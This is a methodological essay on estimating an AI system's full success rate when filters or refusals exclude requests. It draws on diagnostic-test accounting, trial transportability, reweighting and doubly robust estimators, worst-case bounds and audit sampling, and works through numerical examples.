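Researchers who study diagnostic tests have a problem closer to the AI operator's, because a scan may be unreadable and give no answer. They usually report sensitivity, the share of people with the disease whom the test flags, and specificity, the share of people without it whom the test clears. Both come from a table with one row for positive results and one for negative results, but none for unreadable scans. Under the intention-to-diagnose rule, researchers add a third row for these scans and count each one as an error, either a missed case if the patient has the disease or a false alarm if not.

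The invented table below covers 200 patients.

| Scan result | Patients with the disease | Patients without it |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | 81 | 8 |
| Negative | 9 | 72 |
| Unreadable | 10 | 20 |
| Total | 100 | 100 |

If researchers drop the third row, sensitivity is 81 out of 90 and specificity is 72 out of 80, both 90%. If they keep it, both denominators are 100, so sensitivity is 81% and specificity is 72%. Doctors might also treat an unreadable scan as positive and send the patient for more tests, or as negative and send the patient home.

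| How researchers count unreadable scans | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Leave them out | 90% | 90% |
| Count them as wrong (intention to diagnose) | 81% | 72% |
| Count them as positive | 91% | 72% |
| Count them as negative | 81% | 92% |

Schütz (2013), *Die Sechsfeldertafel in Kombination mit einer Intention-to-Diagnose Herangehensweise*, applied the rule to coronary CT angiography, a scan of the heart's arteries that can spare patients a more invasive examination. The thesis is based on a 2012 *BMJ* paper he wrote with Peter Schlattmann and Marc Dewey. He found 120 suitable studies, but only 26, with 2,298 patients, had enough detail to calculate results both with and without unreadable scans. Sensitivity fell from 98.2% to 92.7% when those scans were counted. The share of diseased patients whom the scan missed therefore rose about fourfold, from 1.8% to 7.3%.

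Ma, Suri and Chu (2014), in *A trivariate meta-analysis of diagnostic studies accounting for prevalence and non-evaluable subjects*, reanalysed the same 26 studies. Counting the unreadable scans as wrong, rather than excluding them, lowered sensitivity from 98.0% to 91.7% and specificity from 87.4% to 76.2%.

They think the lower figures are misleading. If the chance of an unreadable scan depends only on whether the patient has the disease, and not on what a clear scan would have shown, leaving those scans out gives the right sensitivity and specificity. Ma and colleagues simulated thousands of meta-analyses in which this was true. With a tenth of the scans unreadable, the intention-to-diagnose figures were about 12% below the true values, while leaving the scans out gave almost no bias.

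The simulations rely on the assumption without testing whether it holds for real scans, and there is some reason to doubt that it does. *Segment-Level Evaluability of Dedicated Non-ECG-Gated Coronary CT Angiography* reports that 63% of 320 patients whose scans were not timed to the heartbeat had at least one unreadable stretch of artery. The left main artery was fully readable in 94% of patients, but the right coronary artery in only 60%. Researchers who drop unreadable stretches may therefore be measuring accuracy mostly on arteries that are easy to image.

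The right way to count also depends on who is using the figures. A patient who already has a readable scan should use the figures that exclude unreadable scans, just as someone whose request has passed a filter should use the served rate. A doctor deciding whether to order a scan needs the figures that include them, because the scan might turn out to be unreadable.

Shinkins, Thompson and colleagues, in *Diagnostic accuracy studies* (2013), argue that no single way of counting inconclusive results is best, and that researchers should count them according to what doctors will do next. In their example, a scan for bladder cancer was inconclusive in 15% of patients. It was right for 99% of the patients with a conclusive result, and for 84% of all patients. Doctors would send patients with inconclusive results for the same further examination as those with positive results. If the inconclusive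 results are therefore counted as positive, the share of positive results that are really cancer falls from 99% to 58%.

Counting every case sometimes barely changes the figure that matters most. In *Diagnostic Accuracy of Coronary CT Angiography*, 78 of 285 arteries were unreadable, and including them cut overall accuracy from 87% to 66%. But 95% of negative results were correct either way. Doctors who use the scan only to rule out disease can therefore trust a negative result just as much, though they will get one less often than they might expect.

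Many researchers don't report inconclusive results at all. Shinkins and colleagues gathered reviews covering 1,156 studies of diagnostic tests, and only 35% of the studies had reported inconclusive results adequately.

### Cases the system was never meant to handle

One objection is that counting every case includes cases nobody expected the system to handle. If someone asks a prescription service for legal advice, a refusal should not count against the service.

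Nüesch and colleagues accept that leaving patients out of a trial's analysis may do no harm if the decision rests only on information from before randomisation and neither patients nor doctors know who is getting which treatment. They add that readers can hardly ever check that these conditions were met. The bladder cancer researchers left out five of 747 scans because of technical failures unrelated to the disease, but they reported the number and the causes.

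Operators could adopt a similar rule. Someone who hasn't seen how a case ended would decide whether it counts as offered, using only what was known when it arrived. If the operator's claim is about renewing prescriptions, this rule would leave out the request for legal advice but keep a request to renew an injectable drug.

### Refusals and caution

Another objection is that scoring refusals as failures gives operators a reason to accept every request. Suppose one operator lets the system from the running example decline 2,000 of the 10,000 requests, while another makes it answer them all.

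| | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| System declines 2,000 requests | 7,600 | 400 | 2,000 |
| System answers everything | 8,700 | 1,300 | 0 |

If refusals count as failures, the second operator scores higher, 87% to 76%, even though its system makes more than three times as many mistakes. The first operator comes out ahead when refusals are excluded, and it could raise its score further by declining more cases.

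This is a good objection to adding refusals and wrong answers together, but not to counting refusals. The best reply is to publish all three numbers, as the third row of the diagnostic table allows, so that readers can weigh the harms themselves. In this example, declining is better overall if a wrong answer does more than about 2.2 times as much harm as a refusal. That is very likely for a prescription, but may not be for a film recommendation.

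### Limits of the comparison with trials

The most serious objection is that intention-to-treat analysis is meant to protect a comparison, and a success rate usually isn't a comparison. Selecting patients before a trial may barely affect the comparison. Ling, Montez-Rath and colleagues (2022), in *A Critical Review of Methods for Real-World Applications*, explain that the treatment effect found in a trial can be wrong for a wider population if the trial's patients differ from that population in characteristics that change how well the treatment works. Characteristics that make everyone do better or worse by the same amount, with or without the treatment, don't cause this error.

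Suppose a drug lowers the risk of death by 5 percentage points in all patients, from 10% to 5% in mild cases and from 40% to 35% in severe ones. Investigators who admit only mild cases will get the 5-point benefit right for everyone. But if they report that 95% of patients on the drug survive, that figure will be much too high for severe cases, where only 65% survive. An AI system's success rate is like the survival figure. It has no comparison group to cancel out the effect of easier cases, so anything that makes the system's cases easier raises it. Similarly, the run-in to the PARADIGM-HF trial left the tested drug's advantage over enalapril intact but probably made its side effects look rarer.

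The sizes of the biases found in drug trials therefore can't be applied to AI systems. The 0.13 that Nüesch and colleagues found is a difference between differences, so it is little help in estimating how far a filter inflates a single rate. The inflation could easily be larger. Studies of diagnostic tests are a better guide, because sensitivity and specificity are also single rates with no comparison group, and missing cases clearly changed them.

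Intention-to-treat applies in full when an operator compares two versions of its system by randomly assigning requests to them. If the new version declines more requests and the operator leaves declined requests out of the comparison, the remaining requests in the two groups are no longer alike. This is the same mistake the investigators made when they dropped the frail patients.

For a single system, the duty to account for every offered case still holds. The 76% is a fair measure of how much of the work the AI system completed, but only a lower limit on the full rate. Counting cases can't show how the system would have done on the excluded requests, and it may not be possible to learn this from the served cases. Lu and Basu (2024), in *Addressing Positivity Violations in Extending Inference to a Target Population*, call groups "unrepresented" when a trial's entry rules exclude them completely.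 Investigators can't work out a treatment's effect on such a group from the trial's own data without further assumptions.

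## The case for correcting the rate by reweighting

Filters often remove many hard requests but not all of them. An AI system's results on the hard requests that still reach it are evidence about how it would handle the ones the filter turned away. To correct a success rate measured only on served requests, analysts give these hard requests extra weight, so that the weighted mix matches the mix people submit.

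Suppose staff sort each request on arrival as routine or complex. The system serves 1,000 requests, of which 900 are routine and 100 complex. It succeeds on 98% of the routine ones and 70% of the complex ones, so the served rate is 95.2%. But half of the requests people bring are complex. If the system did as well on each kind as it does now, its success rate on all requests would be

0.5 × 98% + 0.5 × 70% = 84%.

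Reweighting the rate requires no new tests of the system. Demographers have made similar adjustments for about a century, and researchers now use them to account for the types of road automated vehicles drive on.

### Transportability

Transportability is the study of when and how a result from one population can be applied to another. Pearl and Bareinboim (2014), in *External Validity*, give the example of a trial in Los Angeles that measures a treatment's effect in each age group. New Yorkers are older on average. If the effect at a given age is the same in both cities, the effect in New York is the average of the Los Angeles effects, weighted by the share of New Yorkers in each age group. Bareinboim and Pearl (2016), in *Causal inference and the data-fusion problem*, call such an equation a transport formula and describe how to tell from a causal diagram whether one exists.

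In their 2014 paper, the two complain that researchers "declare threats in public and make assumptions in private". Listing the conditions under which a result would hold elsewhere is harder, and more useful, than warning that it may not.

*Extending inferences from a randomized trial to a new target population* (Dahabreh, Robertson and colleagues, 2018) shows how to do this for patients who stay out of a trial. One example compares heart surgery with medicines alone. Of 2,099 eligible patients, 780 agreed to have their treatment assigned at random. The risk of dying within ten years of surgery was 17.4% in the trial. For the patients who declined to take part, the corrected estimates ranged from 18.2% to 18.9%, depending on the method. The correction was small because the two groups had similar recorded characteristics.

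For an AI system, the served cases correspond to the trial's participants and the excluded cases to the patients who declined. The system is the only treatment, so no comparison group cancels out the effect of easier cases, as with the survival figure in a drug trial. Dahabreh and colleagues show that estimating the average outcome under one treatment therefore requires a stronger assumption than estimating the difference between two treatments.

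Morrison, Gatsonis and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Estimation of Loss-Based Measures of Model Performance under Covariate Shift*, adapted the method to judge a single prediction model. They call features associated with how far off the model's predictions are "prediction error modifiers". An analyst has to adjust for such a feature if it is more common among offered cases than among served ones. For example, the analyst has to adjust for the language of a request if the system performs worse in Portuguese and the filter turns away more Portuguese requests than English ones.

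### The assumptions

Let X be the recorded features of a case, such as its topic and language. Let S be 1 if the operator serves the case and 0 if the filter excludes it. Let Y be 1 if the system succeeds on the case, or would succeed if given it, and 0 otherwise. The correction requires three assumptions.

- No hidden difficulty: among cases with the same features, the system would do as well on the excluded ones as on the served ones. In symbols, P(Y = 1 | X = x, S = 1) = P(Y = 1 | X = x, S = 0).
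- Overlap: every kind of case that people bring has some chance of getting through the filter. In symbols, P(S = 1 | X = x) > 0 for every x that occurs among offered cases.
- Same system and scoring: each case would turn out the same, and receive the same score, if the operator served everything. In symbols, Y(now) = Y(everything served).

If all three hold,

full rate = sum over x of P(Y = 1 | X = x, S = 1) × P(X = x).

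The first factor comes from the served cases and the second from the offered cases. In the example, x takes two values, routine and complex, and the sum is 84%.

An analyst can partly check overlap by looking for kinds of case that the operator never serves, but cannot check the assumption of no hidden difficulty in the same way, because that would require the system's results on excluded cases. Dahabreh and colleagues call their version of this assumption "strong and untestable". Other names for it include conditional exchangeability, selection on observables and missing at random.

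The assumption about the system and its scoring can easily fail. Ung, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Identification strategies for combining an experimental study with external data*, discuss "study engagement effects", the effects of taking part in a study other than those of the treatment. Participants might get extra care or behave differently because someone is watching them. Ling and colleagues give the example of home COVID-19 tests, which people use under supervision in trials and alone afterwards, when false negatives are more likely. An AI operator might have a supervisor watch the system's 100 complex requests and step in when it struggles. If the system received ten times as many, the supervisor couldn't watch them all, and the success rate on complex requests would probably fall below 70%.

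### Three ways to calculate the corrected rate

Anyone can do the sum by hand for two kinds of request, but real requests differ in many ways. Ten yes-or-no features make 1,024 kinds of request, and many of these will have few served requests or none. Analysts therefore fill the gaps with a statistical model of the system's success, the filter, or both.

The outcome-model estimator predicts success.

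1. Fit a model to the served cases that predicts success from X.
2. Use it to predict the chance of success for every offered case.
3. Average the predictions.

In the example, the model predicts 98% for half of the offered cases and 70% for the other half, which gives 84%.

The inverse-odds estimator uses a model of the filter instead.

1. Put the served cases together with a random sample of all offered cases.
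2. For each kind of case, estimate the odds that it comes from the served group rather than from the sample.
3. Give each served case a weight equal to the inverse of those odds.
4. Divide the total weight of the successes by the total weight of all served cases.

With a sample of 1,000 offered requests, the odds for a routine request are 900 to 500, so its weight is 500 ÷ 900, or 0.56. The odds for a complex request are 100 to 500, so its weight is 500 ÷ 100, or 5.

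| Kind of request | Served | In the sample of offered requests | Weight | Served requests after weighting | Successes after weighting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | 900 | 500 | 0.56 | 500 | 490 |
| Complex | 100 | 500 | 5 | 500 | 350 |
| Total | 1,000 | 1,000 | | 1,000 | 840 |

Dividing by the total weight matters when some weights are very large. Dahabreh and colleagues point out that dividing by the number of cases instead can produce impossible results, such as a success rate above 100%.

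An analyst can easily use the wrong weights. Suppose the operator has one log of 2,000 requests, half of them complex, and served 90% of the routine requests and 10% of the complex ones. Ling and colleagues explain that the right weight for a whole population that includes the served group is 1 divided by the chance of being served. The weights are then 1.11 and 10, which are in the same proportion as 0.56 and 5 and so give the same 84%. The inverse odds within this log are the chance of exclusion divided by the chance of being served, or 0.11 and 9. Using these as weights gives the success rate on the excluded requests alone, which is 72.8%. An analyst who reported that as the full rate would understate it by 11 points. The two results fit the inflation identity, since half of 95.2% plus half of 72.8% is 84%.

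The doubly robust estimator combines the two models. It starts with the outcome-model estimate and then uses the served cases to correct the model's mistakes:

full rate ≈ average of m(X) over offered cases + average of w(X) × (Y − m(X)) over served cases.

Here m(X) is the predicted chance of success and w(X) is the weight, scaled so that the weights average 1 over the served cases. Suppose the model is right about routine requests but predicts 90% success on complex ones, when the served complex requests succeed only 70% of the time. The model alone would give a full rate of 94%. Complex requests make up a tenth of the served cases and have a weight of 5, so the correction is 0.1 × 5 × (−20), or −10 points, which lowers the estimate to 84%.

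If the success model is right, its errors average to zero within each kind of case, so wrong weights don't bias the estimate. If the weights and the success model are both wrong, the estimate is usually wrong too. In the table below, the wrong weight for complex requests is 2.

| Predicted success on complex requests | Weight on complex requests | Outcome model alone | Correction (points) | Doubly robust estimate |
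|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% (right) | 2 (wrong) | 84% | 0 | 84% |
| 90% (wrong) | 5 (right) | 94% | −10 | 84% |
| 90% (wrong) | 2 (wrong) | 94% | −4 | 90% |

The doubly robust estimator needs only one of its two models to be accurate. It doesn't protect against differences in difficulty that the recorded features miss, because both models use only those features.

### The cost in precision

The corrected rate is much less certain than the served rate. With 1,000 served cases, the 95% margin of error on the served rate of 95.2% is about ±1.3 points. The margin on the corrected rate of 84% is about ±4.5 points, even if the operator knows the mix of offered cases exactly. It is wider because just 100 complex requests carry half the weight in the corrected rate.

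The operator would need about 11,600 served cases to get back to ±1.3 points with the same filter. Changing the mix of served requests helps more. If 500 of the 1,000 served requests were complex, the margin would be about ±2.1 points. If only 10 were complex, each would have a weight of about 50 and the margin would be roughly ±14 points.

When there are many features, a few unusual cases can dominate a weighted average. Dahabreh and colleagues simulated trials of treatments with known effects. In their smallest trials, with about 200 participants from a population of 2,000, the variance of the weighting estimate was 58 times that of the outcome-model estimate. Dividing by the total weight cut the ratio to 15. The doubly robust estimates had 2 to 3.5 times the variance of the outcome-model estimate. However, these simulations favour the outcome model because all the models had the right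 form, which an analyst with real data can't count on.

Choe, Gangrade and Ramdas ran a harsher test in *Counterfactually Comparing Abstaining Classifiers* (2023). They treat a system's refusals as missing data and estimate its "counterfactual score", which is their term for the full rate. They made up two classifiers that decline cases close to the boundary between two classes. The served rates were 86% and 81%, but the full rates were 86% and 74%, so the served rates understated the gap between the classifiers by more than half. They then estimated the gap in 1,000 simulated datasets of 2,000 cases each, using three kinds of model. A 95% confidence interval should miss the true value 5% of the time.

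| Models used | Misses, outcome model | Misses, weighting | Misses, doubly robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear and logistic regression | 100% | 76% | 100% |
| Random forests | 64% | 14% | 5% |
| A combination of several methods | 91% | 3% | 5% |

The straight-line models failed because neither success nor refusal followed a straight line, so both models in the doubly robust estimator were wrong. With flexible models, the doubly robust intervals missed the true value about as often as they should and were about half as wide as the weighting intervals. This is a good reason to prefer the doubly robust estimator and to be suspicious of a narrow margin of error from an outcome model alone.

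Morrison and colleagues applied all three estimators to a model that predicts lung cancer. They had results for 25,825 people in a screening trial, but wanted to know how well the model would do for everyone in the United States who met the trial's entry rules. They took that wider group's features from a national survey, which included 189 people who met the rules. The trial's participants were better educated and less ethnically diverse. All three corrected estimates of the model's error were similar, and substantially higher than the uncorrected one. The survey didn't track who developed cancer, so nobody knows whether the corrected estimates were right.

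### When difficulty is hidden

The correction to 84% assumes that the 100 complex requests the system served are typical of complex requests. If staff instead read each complex request and pass on only those that look tractable, the 70% success rate is too high for complex requests in general. Nothing in the records of the served cases would show this, because they would look the same if staff had picked the 100 at random.

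The table below uses the log of 2,000 requests to show how the full rate depends on the 900 complex requests that the system never received. It assumes that excluded routine requests are no harder than served ones.

| Success rate on excluded complex requests | Success rate on all complex requests | Full rate |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 70% | 84% |
| 60% | 61% | 79.5% |
| 50% | 52% | 75% |
| 40% | 43% | 70.5% |

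Collecting more data on served requests won't correct the rate. With 100,000 served requests, the margin of error would shrink to about ±0.45 points around 84%, even if the full rate were 70.5%, and a reader might trust the wrong figure more.

Hidden difficulty can also make the corrected rate too low. If staff solve the easier complex requests themselves and pass on only the ones they can't solve, the system's 70% understates how well it would do on complex requests as a whole.

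In *Beyond the Training Distribution*, Ulichney and Coston (2026) compared their doubly robust estimator with simpler ones on simulated data in which an unrecorded factor affected both selection and outcomes. Theirs was among the best when the factor's influence was weak or moderate, but every estimator became more biased as that influence grew.

They also applied their estimator to intensive care records, where doctors know a test result only for the patients they chose to test. For one marker of heart trouble, the estimated error of their prediction model at two hospitals was well above the uncorrected figure. But they couldn't check this estimate, because the untested patients have no results. The same problem arises whenever real selection leaves outcomes permanently unknown, so most of the evidence that these methods work comes from data in which researchers made sure the assumptions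 held.

Reweighting by a feature that is only a proxy for difficulty can also mislead. In a variant of the Los Angeles example, Pearl and Bareinboim suppose that researchers didn't record age and want to adjust for language skill instead. Skill is correlated with age but doesn't influence the treatment's effect. If New Yorkers learn languages younger, a New Yorker and an Angeleno with the same skill will tend to differ in age, and adjusting for skill can give the wrong answer. An operator that uses message length as a proxy for difficulty runs the same risk. If the filter removes long messages about disputes but lets through long, chatty ones about delivery times, the system's success rate on the long messages it serves will be higher than its rate on long messages in general.

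The problem is worst when exclusion depends on the outcome. Bareinboim and Pearl give the example of a training programme study in which people with higher incomes report their earnings more often. They show that no method can then recover the true effect without stronger assumptions. Suppose an operator removes half of its 30 failures on complex requests from the count. The success rate on the remaining 85 complex requests is 82%, and the "corrected" full rate rises from 84% to 90%.

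The best response to possible hidden difficulty is a sensitivity analysis, which calculates how large the hidden difference would have to be to change a decision. *Data integration in causal inference*, a review of methods for combining data sources, recommends doing this routinely. In the example, the full rate falls by 4.5 points for every 10 points by which the system does worse on excluded complex requests. A buyer who needs a full rate of at least 80% can therefore ask whether the system would succeed on fewer than 61% of those requests. Someone who has read a few dozen of them may be able to guess reasonably well.

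### Why more features may not help

One remedy is for staff to record whether each complex request looks tractable, so that analysts can add this to X and the difficulty is no longer hidden. But if staff never give the system a request that looks intractable, overlap fails, because no served case resembles the excluded ones. If all 900 excluded complex requests looked intractable, the full rate could be anywhere from 52.5% to 97.5%. Adding the feature then replaces a precise figure that may be wrong with a range that reflects the uncertainty but is too wide to be much use.

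The same problem is clearest when the system itself declines tasks. Choe and colleagues prove that these refusals involve no hidden difficulty if X is the whole input and the test cases are independent of the training data, because the system has never seen the right answers and so can't base its refusals on them. But a system with a fixed confidence threshold declines the same inputs every time, so its answers to those inputs could be arbitrarily bad and no correction would reveal this.

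In one test, Choe and colleagues compared two image classifiers that made identical predictions and differed only in their fixed thresholds. The confidence interval for the difference between their full rates correctly included zero. This is mildly reassuring, but the errors in the two estimates may have cancelled out, which can't happen when someone estimates the full rate of a single system.

Fixed menus of tasks also violate overlap. Ling and colleagues give the example of a trial limited to people with a body mass index above 35, whose results can't be extended to lighter people if weight changes the treatment's effect. But Dahabreh and colleagues note that limiting a trial to certain places can be harmless if location has no bearing on the outcome once other features are known. Similarly, an operator that serves only one region may be able to estimate its success elsewhere if requests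 there are no harder than similar ones in its own region.

Analysts have to check for gaps in overlap, where the system has never handled a certain kind of request, because the calculations may not reveal them. An outcome model will still produce a prediction for these requests by extending the pattern it found in the others. The weighting estimator leaves them out because there are no served cases to weight. Either way, the full rate can look plausible even though it includes a guess or omits part of the work. If overlap fails, the operator has to run the system on some of the excluded cases or leave that part of the full rate unknown.

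### The logs an operator needs

An operator can't attempt the correction with served cases alone. Adding the totals of accepted and refused requests isn't enough, because they show the share of requests accepted but not the mix of requests. At a minimum, the operator needs the following records.

- The features of all offered cases, or of a random sample of them, with a note of which filter removed each excluded case.
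- The same features for every served case, with the outcome, the version of the system and the scoring rule.
- The dates of both sets, so that they cover the same period and the same users.

The sample of offered requests can be fairly small. In the example, the margin of error is ±4.5 points if the mix is known exactly, ±4.6 if it is estimated from 1,000 offered requests, and about ±5.3 if it is estimated from 100.

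Staff must record features in the same way for served and excluded cases, and before anyone knows the outcome. If they label a request complex because the system got it wrong, the success rate on complex requests will be too low. They should also avoid features that the system affects, such as the length of the conversation. A long conversation with a staff member doesn't mean the same customer would have had a long one with the AI.

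When an agent works over many turns, the log of an excluded case may contain only the opening request. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2026) notes that what users type next may depend on the system's replies, the design of the interface and their own choices. Analysts therefore have to assume that conversations with similar opening requests would continue in similar ways.

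Free text is difficult to reduce to a list of features. In *Doubly-Robust LLM-as-a-Judge*, Guerdan, Whitehouse and colleagues (2025) instead calculate weights from an embedding, a short list of numbers that represents the content of each prompt and response. They wanted to correct the quality ratings that people give to AI responses, since paid raters may skip highly sensitive material. They also asked a language model to imitate raters of different backgrounds and used its ratings to improve the outcome model. Their estimator was more accurate than methods that ignore the skipped ratings. But an embedding may not capture what makes a request hard, in which case the weights don't account for that difficulty.

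Old logs may not match the current mix of cases. *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance* (2026) reports that the prompts people give to language models change considerably over time, and also vary with place and user group. An operator that reweights this month's served rate to match the cases offered last year may therefore be estimating reliability for last year's users.

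Even a complete log misses people who never send a request because they know the system won't accept it. The operator might use pharmacy records or call-centre data to estimate how many such people there are. Without such outside data, the corrected rate covers only the requests that people sent.

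## The case for testing the excluded cases directly

The Utah prescription pilot excludes all injectable drugs, so its records contain no injectable renewals for an analyst to weight more heavily. Overlap fails completely here, and collecting more served cases won't fix it. Dahabreh and colleagues warn that weighting estimators are then inconsistent, which means they can converge on a wrong answer however much data is collected. Outcome models and doubly robust estimators can only extrapolate from the drugs the pilot covers.

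Gaps can also arise by chance, when the system could have served some kind of case but hasn't yet, and more data will fill these. Dahabreh and colleagues suggest a check that can reveal either sort of gap. In the running example of 10,000 requests, the analyst adds up the inverse odds of being served over the 8,000 served requests. The total should be about 2,000, the number excluded. If 500 of the excluded requests are of kinds the system never serves, and the analyst calculates the odds separately for each kind, the total will be only about 1,500. A poor model of the filter can also produce a wrong total.

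The most reliable way to learn how a system performs on the excluded cases is to test it on some of them. Weaker remedies take fewer resources and are sometimes the only ones available.

### Selective labels

Machine-learning researchers call a closely related problem "selective labels", a term from *The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2017). For example, a court learns whether a defendant would return for trial only if the judge releases them, so researchers can score an algorithm's predictions only for released defendants.

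D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, recalls the same difficulty at a company that made very small loans. When a loan officer approved a loan that the AI system would have refused, the repayment records showed which of them was right, but when the officer refused a loan that the system would have approved, there was no repayment record. In medicine, doctors decide whom to test, and *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) cites evidence that scoring a model only on patients with known results can substantially bias estimates of its performance.

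Overlap usually fails in these settings, even when the records include everything the decision-maker saw. De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018) explain in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* that the cases people find easiest to refuse never get an outcome. In New Hampshire, for example, people arrested for murder may be ineligible for release before trial. The researchers propose treating a decision as correct when experts would nearly always make it.

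Researchers tested models on calls to a child-abuse hotline in Allegheny County. In one version, they used made-up outcomes in which staff were always right about the calls they confidently dismissed. A model trained only on the investigated calls did badly on the dismissed ones, but this showed up only when the researchers included dismissed calls in the scoring. An operator could similarly assume that its AI system would fail on the kinds of requests staff always withhold. But staff may withhold a request because of a rule or a habit, and the system might handle it well.

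Many AI operators can run their system on a question it would normally refuse and mark the answer. Courts have a harder problem, because nobody can observe what a detained defendant would have done if released.

### Narrowing the claim

The simplest remedy is to claim nothing about the excluded cases. Doctronic could limit its claims to stable patients renewing a drug on its list.

*Transportability without positivity* (Zivich, Edwards and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this omission with a clinic that wants more of its patients to get tested for sexually transmitted infections. The clinic is choosing between a text message that offers a home test kit and one that invites the patient to walk in. The researchers took data from a real trial of both messages and removed all the women, so that they could check their answers afterwards. Among the remaining men, 53% of those offered a kit got tested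 within six weeks, compared with 21% of those invited to walk in.

The researchers simulated the clinic's patients, 57% of whom were women. Results for men alone are a sound basis for deciding what to send the men, but the clinic also has to send something to the women. If it assumes the men's result applies to everyone, it will overestimate the benefit of the kits, which worked better for men. Similarly, an operator that reports 95% "on served requests" is correct, but the figure is of little use to a buyer who wants to use the system for more kinds of request.

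### Worst-case bounds

The economist Charles Manski instead asks what we can conclude from the data without assuming anything about the missing outcomes. In the running example, the system might fail on all 2,000 excluded requests or succeed on all of them, so its success rate across all requests is between 76% and 96%. The range is always as wide as the excluded share of cases, which here is 20 percentage points.

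Dominitz and Manski (2025), in *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence*, apply the method to an American election poll from May 2024. Fewer than 1.4% of the people contacted responded, and 54.4% of those who did supported Donald Trump. His support among everyone contacted could therefore have been anywhere from 0.7% to 99.4%. Polling more people at the same response rate would not have narrowed the range.

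Bounds can be enough for a decision. In the running example, a buyer who needs a full rate of at least 75% can accept the system and one who needs 97% can reject it, but a buyer who needs 90% can't tell from the bounds whether the system is reliable enough.

Comparing two systems is harder, as an example from Mansouri's *Hidden Tails* (2026) shows when restated in terms of success rates. Suppose only a quarter of cases have known outcomes, half of them "yes" and half "no". A system that always answers "yes" and one that always answers "no" both have a served rate of 50%. If every hidden outcome is "no", the first system's full rate is 12.5% and the second's is 87.5%. If every hidden outcome is "yes", these figures swap, even though the known outcomes are the same.

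Differences in leniency between screeners can narrow the bounds. Lakkaraju and colleagues use the most lenient judges, who leave the fewest outcomes hidden. Suppose an operator assigns requests to its screening staff at random, and the most lenient of them lets through 95%, of which the system gets 90% right. The system's success rate on all requests must then be between 85.5% and 90.5%, apart from sampling error. This method doesn't work if a fixed rule excludes the cases before any of the staff see them.

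### Sensitivity analysis

Dominitz and Manski defend bounds that allow for every possibility against researchers who call them nihilistic. They argue that such bounds are reasonable when nobody understands why the data are missing. An analyst who does know something can add assumptions, but the conclusions become less credible as the assumptions get stronger. Manski calls this the "Law of Decreasing Credibility".

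Lu and Basu designed a sensitivity analysis for gaps in overlap. They divide the people of interest into those a trial represents well, those it barely represents and those it leaves out entirely. They estimate the treatment's effect in the well-represented group by weighting. Then they assume that the effect is k₂ times as large in the barely represented group and k₁ times as large in the group left out:

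overall effect = (p₃ + k₂p₂ + k₁p₁) × effect in the well-represented group,

where p₃, p₂ and p₁ are the shares of people in the three groups, in the same order.

In a trial of two treatments for opioid addiction, 74% of patients on methadone completed treatment, compared with 46% on buprenorphine. Researchers used the trial to study whether methadone would also do better among 166,270 patients in ordinary care. The trial had excluded minors and pregnant women, who made up 2% of these patients. Another 8% belonged to groups that rarely joined the trial. For the remaining 90%, methadone raised completion by an estimated 24.9 percentage points.

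Lu and Basu found that methadone would still have the higher completion rate overall if both multipliers were −4, which would mean it lowers completion by almost 100 points in the other two groups, about the largest drop possible. This is because those groups make up only a tenth of the patients. With the same multipliers, the two drugs would have equal completion rates if the groups made up 20% of the patients, and buprenorphine would have the higher rate if they made up 60%.

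Multipliers work poorly when the success rate is already high, since any multiplier above about 1.05 would push 95% past 100%. Mansouri instead limits how much the odds of success can differ between observed and hidden cases. A 95% success rate means odds of 19 to 1. If the odds on excluded requests can be up to ten times better or worse, they lie between 1.9 to 1 and 190 to 1, so the success rate is between 66% and 99.5%. The table below applies different limits to the running example.

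| Largest allowed difference in odds | Lowest full rate | Highest full rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 95% | 95% |
| 2 times | 94.1% | 95.5% |
| 5 times | 91.8% | 95.8% |
| 10 times | 89.1% | 95.9% |
| 20 times | 85.7% | 95.9% |
| No limit | 76% | 96% |

The system would succeed on 55% of excluded requests, where its odds of success are between 15 and 16 times lower than on served ones. An analyst who assumed the odds differed by at most a factor of ten, and thought that limit generous, would therefore report a range that misses the true success rate across all requests, 87%. The analyst can't tell from the served cases which limit is right.

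Mansouri's own method sets a separate limit for each group of cases with the same recorded features, and it needs some observed cases in each group. If the system never serves a kind of request, an analyst has to compare that kind with something else, such as the overall served rate used in the table, which makes the limit even harder to choose.

### Simulation from outside knowledge

Sometimes other sources contain information about the missing group. Zivich and colleagues combine a statistical model of the observed cases with a simulation of the missing ones.

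1. Fit a model to the trial's men that predicts who gets tested after each message.
2. Use outside evidence, such as other studies or a panel of experts, to estimate how women's responses differ, with a range of plausible values.
3. Adjust the model's predictions by that difference to get predictions for women.
4. Repeat the calculation thousands of times with values drawn from the range, so that the final answer reflects the uncertainty.

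With accurate information about women, this method gave almost the same answer as the full trial, but less precisely. When the researchers reversed the direction of the difference between men and women, it overestimated the benefit of home kits. The accurate information came from the women they had removed, so the close match is good evidence that the calculation works, but not that a clinic could find equally accurate information elsewhere.

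The supposedly simpler alternatives also require assumptions. Applying the men's result to everyone amounts to a simulation in which the difference between men and women is exactly zero, which is a stronger assumption than a range of plausible differences. Assuming that every woman gets tested, or that none does, gives Manski's worst-case bounds.

An AI operator might use this approach if it turned away all requests in Portuguese but had published test results in both languages. If those results suggest that the system would do 20 to 50 points worse in Portuguese, and all 2,000 excluded requests are in Portuguese, the full rate is between 85% and 91%. But this range could be wrong if the test questions don't resemble what Portuguese speakers would ask the operator's system.

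### Scoring an audit sample

An audit sample replaces these assumptions with results. Suppose an auditor picks 400 of the 2,000 excluded requests at random, runs the system on them and finds that it gets 220 right, or 55%. The estimated full rate is then

0.8 × 95% + 0.2 × 55% = 87%.

The 95% margin of error on the 55% is about ±4.9 points. Because excluded requests make up only a fifth of all requests, this adds just ±1 point of uncertainty to the full rate. Including the sampling error in the served rate, which is based on 8,000 requests, barely changes the margin. The auditor doesn't need to know why the filter excluded each request or which features make a request hard.

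| Excluded requests scored | Margin on their success rate | Margin on the full rate |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | ±13.8 points | ±2.8 points |
| 100 | ±9.8 points | ±2.0 points |
| 400 | ±4.9 points | ±1.0 point |
| 1,000 | ±3.1 points | ±0.6 points |

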